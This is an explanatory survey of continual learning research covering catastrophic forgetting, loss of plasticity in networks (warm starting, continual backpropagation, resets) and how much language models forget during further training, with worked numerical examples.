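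A frozen network never learns new features, and Ramasesh and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy. They took a mid-sized Vision Transformer and either trained only a new output layer or fine-tuned the whole network. On breeds of pets, the frozen version scored 89% and the fine-tuned one 91%, but the gap was much larger on clip art (31% against 81%) and house numbers (31% against 92%). *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) constructs a dataset on which frozen pretrained features make correct classification impossible. Janson and colleagues themselves suspected that their network had already seen most of what the benchmarks contained. Frozen features are therefore a baseline that any method starting from a pretrained network should beat, but they solve continual learning only where the network has already learned the features it needs during pretraining.

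### How much of what a task taught survives

Davari and colleagues concluded that plain fine-tuning often leaves representations with little forgetting and no loss of critical information. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, a group that includes van de Ven and Tuytelaars, argued that this conclusion depends on the yardstick. A probe can do fairly well on a task before the network has ever trained on it, because features from other tasks are useful too. A probe's final score therefore includes accuracy that the task never supplied. They propose dividing the loss by the gain:

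$$\text{relative forgetting}=\frac{\text{accuracy just after the task}-\text{accuracy later}}{\text{accuracy just after the task}-\text{accuracy just before it}}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers for a task with five classes, where guessing scores 20%.

| | Before the task | Just after | After later tasks | Points lost | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original readout | 20% | 90% | 27% | 63 | 63/70 = 90% |
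| Linear probe | 70% | 90% | 72% | 18 | 18/20 = 90% |

The representation gained only 20 points from training on the task and has since lost 18 of them. This loss seems small when measured in points, because it is less than a third of the output's loss.

Real networks behaved much like this. Hess and colleagues trained a ResNet on 19 tasks of five classes each. Except on the first few tasks, both the representation and the output lost nearly everything that a task had added. To find out why the first tasks looked different, they left out each of the first nine tasks in turn and trained a twin network on the rest of the sequence. Just after a task, the network that had trained on it beat its twin by 12 to 23 points on a probe. After all 19 tasks, the lead was at most about 2 points, little more than the margin of error. The later tasks also taught the knowledge that survived from the early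 ones.

They also measured the effect of this forgetting. They kept a copy of the network after every task and trained a probe on the features of all the copies together. The copies retain everything the fine-tuned network learned, including what it later forgot. On a new task outside the sequence, this probe scored 36.5 points above a random network, compared with 24.9 for the fine-tuned network alone. Learning without forgetting narrowed the gap, reaching 32.1 points, but replay with 20 examples per class (24.7) and PackNet (19.5) did not. PackNet forgot nothing, but the features it reserved for one task were less useful for others.

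Pretraining didn't remove the problem in their tests. A network pretrained on ImageNet, the source of the pictures in these tasks, started with good features for all of them but quickly lost much of that generality. This seems to contradict what Ramasesh and colleagues found, but the conditions were harsher. The network was much smaller than the largest Transformer, and it trained for about 1,000 steps on each of 19 tasks, compared with 200 steps on each of ten tasks for the Transformer.

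Later evidence suggests that some of the knowledge a network seems to lose is erased, while the rest remains in a changed form. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tried to undo the change in a network's features with a linear transformation. This restored most of the accuracy of probes on the old task, but some of the loss remained for every training method except Learning without Forgetting.

Davari and colleagues therefore measured something different from Hess and colleagues, and their results are compatible. The probe's score matters for someone who wants to recover an old task and still has some of its data, because training a new readout takes little compute. For a system meant to accumulate knowledge over many tasks, the share of the gain that survives matters more, and with plain fine-tuning that share was close to zero.

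### Why larger language models keep rare skills

Forgetting can also happen during ordinary pretraining on shuffled data, if a skill appears so rarely that training on other examples overwrites it before it appears again. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that this is one reason larger language models learn things that smaller ones don't.

Their theory starts from a linear model that handles several tasks with a fixed number of features. The best such model keeps the features with the highest utility, which is how often a task appears times how much the feature reduces that task's loss. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and has two features, which reduce its loss by 1 and 0.2. A rare task makes up the other 5% and has one feature, which reduces its loss by 1. The utilities are 0.95, 0.19 and 0.05. A model with room for two features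 uses both for the common task, however long it trains. With room for three, it learns the rare task as well.

The smaller model does learn something from each batch of rare examples, but the common task then pulls the weights back. The strength of that pull has a limit:

$$\lVert G\rVert\le 2\sqrt{\lambda\,\delta}$$

Here $G$ is the gradient from the common tasks, $\lambda$ is their largest utility, and $\delta$ is the part of them that the model has not yet learned. A large model can bring $\delta$ close to zero. The common examples then produce almost no gradient, so what the model has learned about the rare task stays in place until that task appears again.

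To test this in real language models, Huang and colleagues pretrained OLMo-type models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in examples of small artificial tasks, such as judging which of two arbitrary tokens comes first in a hidden order, at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. These models also answered correctly for pairs they had not seen, so they had not just memorised examples.

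A second experiment separated forgetting from lack of data by keeping the total number of examples fixed. The models got the examples either one in every batch or in bunches, up to 100 at once every 100 batches. Longer gaps led to worse results. The gradients also fit the theory. For the units most involved in the task, Huang and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task. The cosine averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million weights, with large swings from batch to batch, and was practically zero in one with 1 billion.

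Andrew Lampinen, one of the researchers on that study, concludes more broadly in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that scale and pretraining have greatly reduced interference in large language models without eliminating it. The study's experiments support the claim about scale for models of up to 4 billion weights and for two artificial tasks. Huang and colleagues add that showing a model more examples of a skill may be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model. However, the rare examples recurred in all their runs, so the results don't establish how long a large model would keep a skill it was never trained on again.

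## 2019 to 2026: networks that lose the ability to learn

Most of the work described so far aimed to stop networks from losing old abilities. From about 2019, more researchers studied the other half of the stability-plasticity dilemma, asking why networks become worse at learning. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen calls this loss of plasticity forward interference, because earlier learning gets in the way of later learning.

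### Warm starting

A company that collects new data every day would like to continue training yesterday's network instead of starting again. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested a simple version of this. They randomly split a set of images into two halves, trained a network on the first half until it stopped improving, and then continued training it on both halves. For comparison, they trained a second network on both halves from random weights. The warm-started network still trained on the old images, and the new ones were of the same kind, so forgetting should not have been a problem.

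The warm-started network fitted its training pictures just as well but often did worse on pictures it had not seen. The table shows accuracy on these unseen pictures for networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

| Pictures | Network | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes of photographs | 18-layer ResNet | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| 100 classes of photographs | 18-layer ResNet | 41.4% | 35.0% |
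| House numbers | 18-layer ResNet | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| House numbers | Small three-layer network | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Ten classes of photographs | Linear classifier | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The linear classifier lost almost nothing, probably because its loss has a single minimum that training reaches from any starting point. For the ResNet, a few passes through the first half of the data were enough to hurt performance. When the images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap grew with each addition.

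Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took just as long to train, and their final weights had little in common with the weights they started from, so they had in effect forgotten the first half. Penalizing large weights helped both kinds of network but left a gap between them. None of the experiments used randomly altered copies of the pictures or a falling learning rate, which are standard in practice, so the gaps in the table may not carry over to well-tuned systems.

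Their remedy, shrink and perturb, changes every weight once before each new round of training:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\lambda\,\theta_i+\text{noise},\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

In a simple network with $L$ layers, multiplying all the weights by $\lambda$ multiplies the output scores by $\lambda^L$. If a three-layer network gives a picture a score of 5 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", it is 99% confident in "cat". With $\lambda=0.6$ the scores become 1.08 and 0, so the answer is still "cat" but the confidence drops to 75%. A warm-started network already fits its old examples, so they produce almost no gradient and the new examples dominate the training. Shrinking the weights lowers the network's confidence, so the old examples produce a substantial gradient again. With $\lambda=0.6$ and a little noise, the ResNet was as accurate as one trained from scratch and trained much faster.

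### Two thousand tasks in a row

Ash and Adams's networks could still fit the new data but did worse on unseen pictures. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes this failure from one in which a network can no longer fit its training data. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, studied the latter with colleagues at the University of Alberta.

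In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues built a very long sequence of tasks from ImageNet. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, with 600 training and 100 test pictures per class. A thousand classes make about half a million pairs, so the tasks never ran out, and later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones. The network trained on each pair for 250 passes before moving to the next. The experimenters reset the readout at each change of task. A linear classifier consists only of a readout, so it started afresh every time and gave a steady baseline.

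The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as the linear classifier or worse, whatever the step size. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%. The test measured only how well the network learned each new pair, so forgetting could not have lowered the score.

A second test started with five classes of photographs and added five at a time until there were 100, keeping all the old photographs available. An 18-layer ResNet that continued training did better than one retrained from scratch until there were about 40 classes. Then it fell behind, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

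In the reinforcement-learning tests, a simulated ant with eight joints earned rewards for moving forwards efficiently. Dohare and colleagues changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. When the friction stayed constant, the agent improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. Most published experiments stop at about 3 million steps, which may be why few people had noticed. Forgetting played a part in this result, since the agent lost a good way of walking as well as the ability to relearn it.

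### Dead units, large weights and redundant features

A network's starting weights are the only difference between its first task and its 2,000th. Dohare and colleagues studied how those weights change, using a test that takes less compute and consists of hundreds of pixel permutations of handwritten digits. They found three changes that accompanied the decline in the network's ability to learn.

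Some units died, meaning that they output zero for every example. The usual hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input becomes negative for every example, no gradient passes through the unit and its incoming weights stop changing. At one step size, up to 25% of the units had died after 800 tasks.

The weights also grew, which in a network with normalised layers acts like a shrinking step size. The output of such a network depends on the direction of a weight vector but not its length. A step of length 0.1 at right angles to a vector of length 1 turns it by 5.7 degrees, while the same step turns a vector of length 10 by 0.6 degrees.

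The third change was a fall in effective rank, which measures how many different features a layer really provides. It uses the layer's singular values, the strengths of the independent directions in which its activations vary. If $p_k$ is the share of direction $k$ in their total,

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big)$$

Four equally strong directions give 4. If one direction has 97% of the strength and three others have 1% each, the result is about 1.2, so the four features are equivalent to little more than one.

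These measures do not explain everything. Networks trained with dropout looked the same as ordinary ones on all three and still lost plasticity faster.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues responded with an algorithm that keeps giving the network fresh random units. It scores each hidden unit by how much it contributes to the next layer:

$$u_i\leftarrow 0.99\,u_i+0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|$$

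Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. A unit with output 0.1 and outgoing weights 0.2 and −0.3 contributes 0.05, and one with output 2 and the same weights contributes 1. The running average $u_i$ is the unit's utility. Each update has four steps.

1. Take an ordinary gradient step on the current examples.
2. Update the utility and the age of every hidden unit.
3. For each layer, add a tiny fraction of its mature units, those above a minimum age, to a counter.
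4. When the counter exceeds 1, take the mature unit with the lowest utility, give it new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights to zero, reset its age and utility, and subtract 1 from the counter.

A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it has no effect on the network's answers until training changes them. The age limit keeps the unit from being replaced immediately. In the test with 100 classes, the fraction was 0.00001 and the last layer had 512 units, so the algorithm replaced one of them about every 200 updates.

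With this change, the ResNet no longer fell behind a retrained one. On the ImageNet pairs, the network kept its accuracy over 5,000 tasks and was slightly more accurate than a network that started again for each task. On the last task, it needed ten passes through the data, while the fresh network needed about 125. The ant also kept improving, but the algorithm needed a small weight penalty as well, without which the results depended heavily on the settings.

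The *Nature* paper concludes that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. Its experiments show that randomness helps in some settings, but not that it is always necessary. On the ImageNet pairs, a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation, closely related to weight decay) also let the network keep improving over 5,000 tasks, without any random component. On the permuted digits the penalty only slowed the decline, and in a walking test with another simulated robot it did not fully prevent a decline.

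Continual backpropagation also does not address forgetting. It measures a unit's utility on current data, so a unit that serves only an old task scores low and may be replaced. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term measure of utility as a possible solution.

Later methods mostly refine the choice of what to reset. Farias and Jozefiak (2025), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, reset a unit when it appears to have practically stopped firing. Their method has one setting, and it is less sensitive to that setting than rival methods are to theirs. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2026), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, reset individual weights. In small networks and in networks with layer normalisation, this worked better than resetting whole units.

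### How much ordinary training methods can prevent

Layer normalisation rescales the inputs to a layer's units, separately for each example, so that they have mean 0 and variance 1. In the toy problems of *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023), such designs, which smooth the loss landscape, preserved plasticity better than any other remedy tested. Dohare and colleagues had found that normalisation made networks lose more plasticity, but they tested a version of batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using statistics gathered over many examples.

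Lyle, Zheng and colleagues argued in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) that plasticity loss has several independent causes, so a remedy for one leaves the others in place. They combined layer normalisation, which keeps the units' inputs in a healthy range, with a small weight penalty, which stops the weights from growing. They trained three kinds of network on 20 tasks in a row, changing the images or their labels every 75,000 steps, and accuracy tended to improve over the sequence. The combination also helped on wildlife photographs from a series of camera locations.

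Twenty tasks is a short sequence compared with 2,000, and Dohare and colleagues note that the loss of plasticity accumulates and may not appear over a few tasks. The combination also transfers poorly to reinforcement learning. Layer normalisation brought modest gains to agents playing Atari games, but the weight penalty interfered with their learning. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), layer normalisation restored performance on the training data but not reliably on new data. Agents did well on both when trained with either a gentle form of shrink and perturb or a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values.

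### Whether sudden changes are to blame

Many of these experiments switch tasks abruptly, and some researchers suspect that the abrupt switch itself causes much of the damage. Lyle and colleagues studied networks that memorised one set of random labels and then had to learn another. After the switch, the network assigns high probability to answers that are now wrong, so the gradients are large, and at first they push a unit's input up or down for all examples alike. Many units end up always off or always on, and those that are always on act as linear functions. Changing all the labels at once did severe damage over repeated rounds, but changing 1% at a time, more often, so that the total change was the same, did very little.

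Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether networks still lose the ability to learn when their tasks change gradually. On handwritten digits with random labels, the training accuracy of an unprotected network fell from 100% to chance level after 50 tasks. They then blended each old label into the new one through intermediate stages. With two stages the accuracy still dropped, but with 50 it stayed almost perfect. Experiments with a small language model on artificial text gave a similar result.

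They also prove that gradient descent can follow a solution through a series of small changes. The proof assumes that each change only shifts and stretches the loss landscape, so every valley keeps its depth. It therefore leaves out the case in which a network would get stuck, where its current valley becomes a bad one. Blending is also hard to use as a remedy because, much like replay, it requires data from the old and new tasks at the same time.

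Networks can lose the ability to learn even when change is gradual. In another test by Dohare and colleagues, a tiny network tracked a function while one input bit flipped at regular intervals, and its error eventually rose with all six types of unit they tried. The ant's performance also collapsed on a floor of constant friction, although only its own behaviour changed.

### Language models lose a little, and late

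In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained each of eight models, with 5 million to 314 million weights (excluding token embeddings), on eight languages in turn. They used 5 billion tokens per language and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell. All the models used layer normalisation and weight decay.

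Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined from the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights declined only after the seventh. The larger models first got better, by more than 1.5% in the largest, because practice with other languages helped. The later decline was small as well, and they had to average neighbouring measurements to locate where it began. Their best fit for the number of language blocks $T$ before the decline, in a model with $P$ weights, is

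$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

Doubling the model's size thus delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion weights, and after about 9 trillion for 7 billion. This fits earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent effect. The prediction for 7 billion weights is still a long extrapolation, since that is 22 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

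Three of the smaller models also declined when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues shuffled all eight languages together, so sudden changes cannot fully explain the decline. They found no single cause inside the networks. In one layer of the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units had become nearly inactive, but the 12-million-weight model declined most, even though its number of inactive units did not keep rising.

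Lampinen argues that the problem is not fatal, since developers already train language models in several very different stages, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and this would not work if each stage badly damaged the next. The argument is sound for a handful of stages, and Dohare and colleagues expect little benefit from their algorithm in ordinary fine-tuning. The argument is weaker for a system that would go on learning for years.

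### A world bigger than the agent

Sutton's group thinks AI systems should learn in that open-ended way. Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) holds that the world is far too complex for any agent to represent fully. No fixed set of weights would then be good enough everywhere, so an agent does best by continually adapting to the part of the world it is in.

Suppose a model consists of one number, its prediction. The correct answer is 1 for a hundred steps, then 0 for a hundred steps, alternating indefinitely. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. A model that moves halfway towards the latest answer at every step makes squared errors of 1, 0.25, 0.06 and so on after each switch, an average of about 0.013. The rule that generates the answers never changes, but the model that keeps learning does much better because a single number cannot represent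 the cycle. It forgets the previous answer after every switch, and in this case forgetting is the best use of its capacity.

The example also exposes a weakness in the argument, because a model with an extra input indicating the current phase could learn both answers once and stop. Whether an agent needs to keep learning forever depends on what it can represent, and larger models can represent more. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) addresses this objection by treating the agent as part of its environment, which limits the agent whatever its capacity. This establishes that some limit always exists, but the practical question is how much performance an agent of a given size loses when it stops learning.

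Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, apply the argument to systems in use. Developers usually train an agent, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance drops. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi think this wastes information wherever the system still receives a reliable reward signal and the world is too complex for it to master. They list four reasons a frozen agent goes out of date: its own actions change the world, the world changes on its own, people change the goals, and situations arise that training did not cover. A program that plays checkers perfectly can stop learning.

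In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced an algorithm that matches drivers with passengers and updates itself from the results. Each match moves a driver, which changes the options for the next match. Lyft credits the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. The system's developers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they alternated it with the old algorithm in live tests before using it everywhere.

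Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining can count as continual learning if the system itself decides when to do it. Whether an agent should update itself without a person's approval remains in dispute. The researchers answer safety concerns by arguing that frozen agents also become unsafe as the world changes, which is a good reason to update agents but doesn't show that the updates should be automatic. Their experiment, a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, compares an agent that keeps learning with a frozen one. It doesn't show how much constant learning would gain over frequent retraining, the alternative most developers would consider.

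## 2023 to 2026: how much language models forget in further training

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but often answers plain questions poorly. Developers then train it further, usually in several stages.

1. Continued pretraining uses more raw text, often from one field such as programming. Many models skip this stage.
2. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example requests and good answers.
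3. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better one more likely. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).
4. Reasoning training teaches the model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers use SFT on worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts.

Each stage can damage what the model learned before.

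### Five tasks in a row

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models on five writing tasks in sequence, including text simplification and headline writing, using only the current task's data for each. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, and also tested reading comprehension. The table shows accuracy before the first task and after the last for BLOOMZ, a family of openly available models.

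| Weights | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, after | Reading, before | Reading, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 36.8% | 27.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 42.7% | 30.1% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 48.8% | 33.1% |

Luo and colleagues measured forgetting as the average percentage fall from the starting score. For knowledge, the fall grew from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest, so they concluded that larger models forgot more, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues had found the opposite.

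But guessing scores 25% on these questions, and every model ended close to that on the knowledge test. The largest model fell furthest because it started highest, as Luo and colleagues suggest. The reading test allows a better comparison, and there the largest model kept a larger share of its score above guessing. It lost 15.7 of 23.8 points (66%), while the smallest lost 9.5 of 11.8 (81%).

In one comparison, a model forgot less if it had already been trained on varied examples. The knowledge score of LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion weights, fell from 37.3% to 24.1%. The score of Alpaca, the same model after instruction tuning on 52,000 varied examples, fell from 39.3% to 29.9%. Mixing 10,000 of those examples into the training data for the five tasks also reduced LLaMA's forgetting.

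Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan were less pessimistic in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), arguing that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt without erasing its abilities, and that a different prompt can bring back a lost ability. For example, a model fine-tuned to write headlines might treat a passage followed by a question as a request for a headline.

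### Counting the questions that flip

Unlike the previous two studies, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) looked at models that developers had trained for real use. It compared nearly 30 published models with the versions they had started from, on about 100 sub-benchmarks.

They counted individual questions because an average can hide losses. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training may have kept all 60, or it may have lost ten and gained ten others. Forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions that go from right to wrong. They call the share that goes from wrong to right backward transfer, but that term usually means the net effect on old tasks, so "gains" is clearer here.

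Lucky guesses inflate both counts. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among $k$ options. When it guesses, it is wrong $k-1$ times for every time it is right. If its accuracy is $a$, the share of questions it gets right by luck is therefore

$$x=\frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

Harmon and colleagues multiply the lucky share before training by the share of wrong answers after it, and subtract the result:

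$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

If accuracy on a test with four options per question drops from 80% to 70% and no wrong answer becomes right, raw forgetting is 10 points. The share of questions answered correctly by luck before training is 20/3, or 6.7%. The model gets 30% of those wrong afterwards, which accounts for 2 points and leaves 8 points of forgetting. The paper's text gives about 6 for this example, which doesn't follow from its formulas.

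The correction is probably too small because it assumes that a question first answered correctly by luck is as likely as any other to be answered wrong later. But a model that didn't know the answer before often still doesn't know it, and a fresh guess is wrong three times out of four. For example, a model with 80% accuracy whose knowledge doesn't change would guess on 26.7% of the questions, and 5% of all questions would go from right to wrong by luck (26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4). The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, so the other 3.7 points would be wrongly counted as forgetting.

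Real models tend to repeat their guesses, which makes such flips rarer. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-weight model that seems to have changed very little in training, lost 1.3 points and gained 1.4, which gives a rough idea of the noise. When Harmon and colleagues counted only the questions on which two runs of the same model agreed, they found much the same pattern.

### What each stage cost

The table gives the corrected results as percentages of all questions, from the lowest to the highest model in each group.

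| Training | Models | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 to 32 billion weights | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3 to 32 billion | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ and three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, 7 to 32 billion | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
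| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7 to 32 billion | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| The same, much data from several fields | OpenThinker, 7 to 32 billion | 2.9–12.6 | 5.3–9.7 |
| The same, much data on code | Nemotron code models, 7 and 14 billion | 14.9–17.7 | 5.8–6.7 |

In most rows the losses are moderate, and instruction tuning and reasoning training usually produced gains at least as large as the losses. Continued pretraining on one subject did worse because its benefits rarely spread to other subjects. For instance, the math-trained Qwen model lost 20 points on the liberal arts.

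The largest gains were in mathematics. Llama's base model solved about 4% of free-form mathematics problems, and the version trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 solved 52%. That version also gained 29 points on logic. Part of these gains comes from better access to old knowledge, because a base model often fails to give a usable answer to a plain question. s1.1 and LIMO gained 14 to 35 points on free-form mathematics, which is better evidence of new skill because they started from models that could already follow instructions.

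The largest losses were in the groups labelled culture and knowledge, where Llama lost 25 and 21 points after instruction tuning. But the culture group consists of only two tests, one about sports and one about recommending films, and the knowledge group includes a test of counting objects. Law, history and geography come under liberal arts, a much broader group, where Llama lost 7.6 points and the Qwen2.5 models lost 5.3 to 8.7. Instruction tuning therefore did reduce the models' factual knowledge, but probably by less than the losses in the culture and knowledge groups suggest.

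Larger models usually forgot less. Losses from instruction tuning fell from 13.0 points in the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder to 8.4 in the largest, and losses in the s1.1 series fell from 7.7 to 3.9. Harmon and colleagues report the same trend for continued pretraining on code, but their totals from the smallest model to the largest were 6.8, 7.6, 8.0 and 6.4, which is not a consistent decline.

They also tried to undo forgetting by merging, which here means averaging the model's weights from before and after training. This failed badly for two of the three models, OpenThinker3 and Qwen2.5-Coder. Merging OpenThinker3 with its starting point produced a model that often repeated words without reaching an answer. Training had moved OpenThinker3's weights by about 20% of their original length, and Qwen2.5-Coder's by 87%. The first OpenThinker's weights had moved by only 1.8%, and merging improved it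 slightly.

However, how far a model's weights moved did not predict how much it forgot. The first OpenThinker and OpenThinker3 started from the same 7-billion-weight model. OpenThinker3's weights moved about ten times as far, but it lost 8.4 points while the first OpenThinker lost 12.6. As in the two-weight example, the direction of a change can matter more than its size.

### A controlled test on newer models

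Published models differ in many ways at once, so Harmon and colleagues could not isolate causes cleanly. For *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) did their own training. They trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, for one pass each over legal or medical data mixed with general data. They measured the percentage change from each model's starting score on 28 benchmarks.

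In a controlled comparison, further instruction tuning lowered scores by 12.7% on average, while DPO lowered them by less than 3%. DPO after instruction tuning recovered some of the losses. On a subset of the models, reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as DPO on average, perhaps because the model trains on its own outputs. Harmon and colleagues had found no consistent difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, but their models also differed in data and starting point.

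Further training often caused damage that standard tests do not measure. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-weight Qwen 3 model scored 0.4% higher on a hard knowledge test but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests. After instruction tuning, Gemma models complied with underspecified requests 55% less often, and their answers became 39% less verbose.

Thede and colleagues count all of this as forgetting, which is too broad a use of the word. A model that gives shorter answers after training on short answers has learned from its training data, even if some users dislike the result. The multilingual losses are a more convincing example of forgetting because nobody wanted them.

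Size had no consistent effect here, so the advantage Harmon and colleagues found for larger models may depend on the training recipe or the model family. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025. Repeating the comparison on the strongest closed models of 2026 would require their versions from before each training stage, which outsiders usually don't have.

### Why the studies disagree

Luo and colleagues found that models' scores on knowledge questions fell almost to the level of guessing, while in Harmon and colleagues' study most models switched from right to wrong answers on fewer than a tenth of all questions. Differences in training explain much of this. Luo and colleagues trained on one narrow task at a time, making three passes over each with no other data mixed in, whereas developers usually train on a broad mixture that rehearses many skills at once. Harmon and colleagues describe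 this as a gap between continual learning experiments and how people train language models in practice.

Published models trained on narrow data also forgot a lot. OpenMath2 was trained on a large set of mathematics problems, starting from an 8-billion-weight model that scored 54.5 points above guessing. It lost 28.8 of those points. When there is plenty of data, its breadth seems to affect forgetting more than its volume. Small datasets caused little forgetting, whatever their subject.

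Training on a narrow dataset can cause much less forgetting if it includes some protection. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Plain fine-tuning caused forgetting, but adding a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones, prevented nearly all of it. The idea resembles a 2016 method called learning without forgetting.

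Studies also differ in what they accept as an answer. Harmon and colleagues found that a code model asked who was president might reply with a program containing the name. Another model, given multiple-choice questions whose options were numbers, replied with the number instead of the letter. When the researchers tested models after continued pretraining with a plain question in chat format, forgetting appeared severe. It appeared less severe when the prompt began with a few worked examples of the expected format. Using a second language model to find the answer in the reply also made some results less extreme, but the overall trends stayed the same.

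*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training models to reason in Greek, reports that all 12 fine-tuned versions scored about 3 points lower on a test of common sense. The drop looked like forgetting but was an artefact of how the test elicited answers.

Real forgetting and format problems can also occur together. In *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026), researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on short passages of textbook prose. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions started at 70.9% and fell by 2.4 to 3.8 points in every chain of training longer than one pass. The probability that the model gave to the four valid answer letters also fell, from 100% to between 85% and 91%, so some of the change was in format. But in the deployed version, accuracy on computer networks, one of the subjects it was supposed to be learning, dropped by 10.5 points, and a general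 drift in format wouldn't obviously affect one subject more than the others. The model's open-ended answers became more similar to the reference answers, so a team that tracked only this similarity would have seen steady improvement.

An answer in the wrong format is still a failure for the user, but a better prompt may be enough to fix it, whereas prompting cannot restore knowledge the model has lost.

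### Hidden facts and erased facts

A model can also retain knowledge that it fails to use, for reasons unrelated to format. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) trained models on eight varied tasks in sequence and found that accuracy on an earlier task could drop to zero and then rebound during later training. Accuracy would be unlikely to recover this way if the model had lost the knowledge.

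Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) worked out how this can happen in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a small language model on invented biographies, with questions such as where a person comes from. People in group A had hometowns from one half of a list of cities, and people in group B had hometowns from the other half. The model then learned about new people whose hometowns all came from B's half. Its recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered although A never reappeared in the training data, and then slowly and permanently declined.

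The collapse happens because every new answer lies in B's half, so training pushes the internal state for every person towards B's cities. Suppose that, for someone from Boston, the model scores Boston at 5, Denver at 3, and Tokyo, a city in B's half, at 2. If the push adds 4 to every city in B's half, Tokyo now scores highest, at 6. Boston still scores higher than Denver, so the model still holds the fact but can't produce it.

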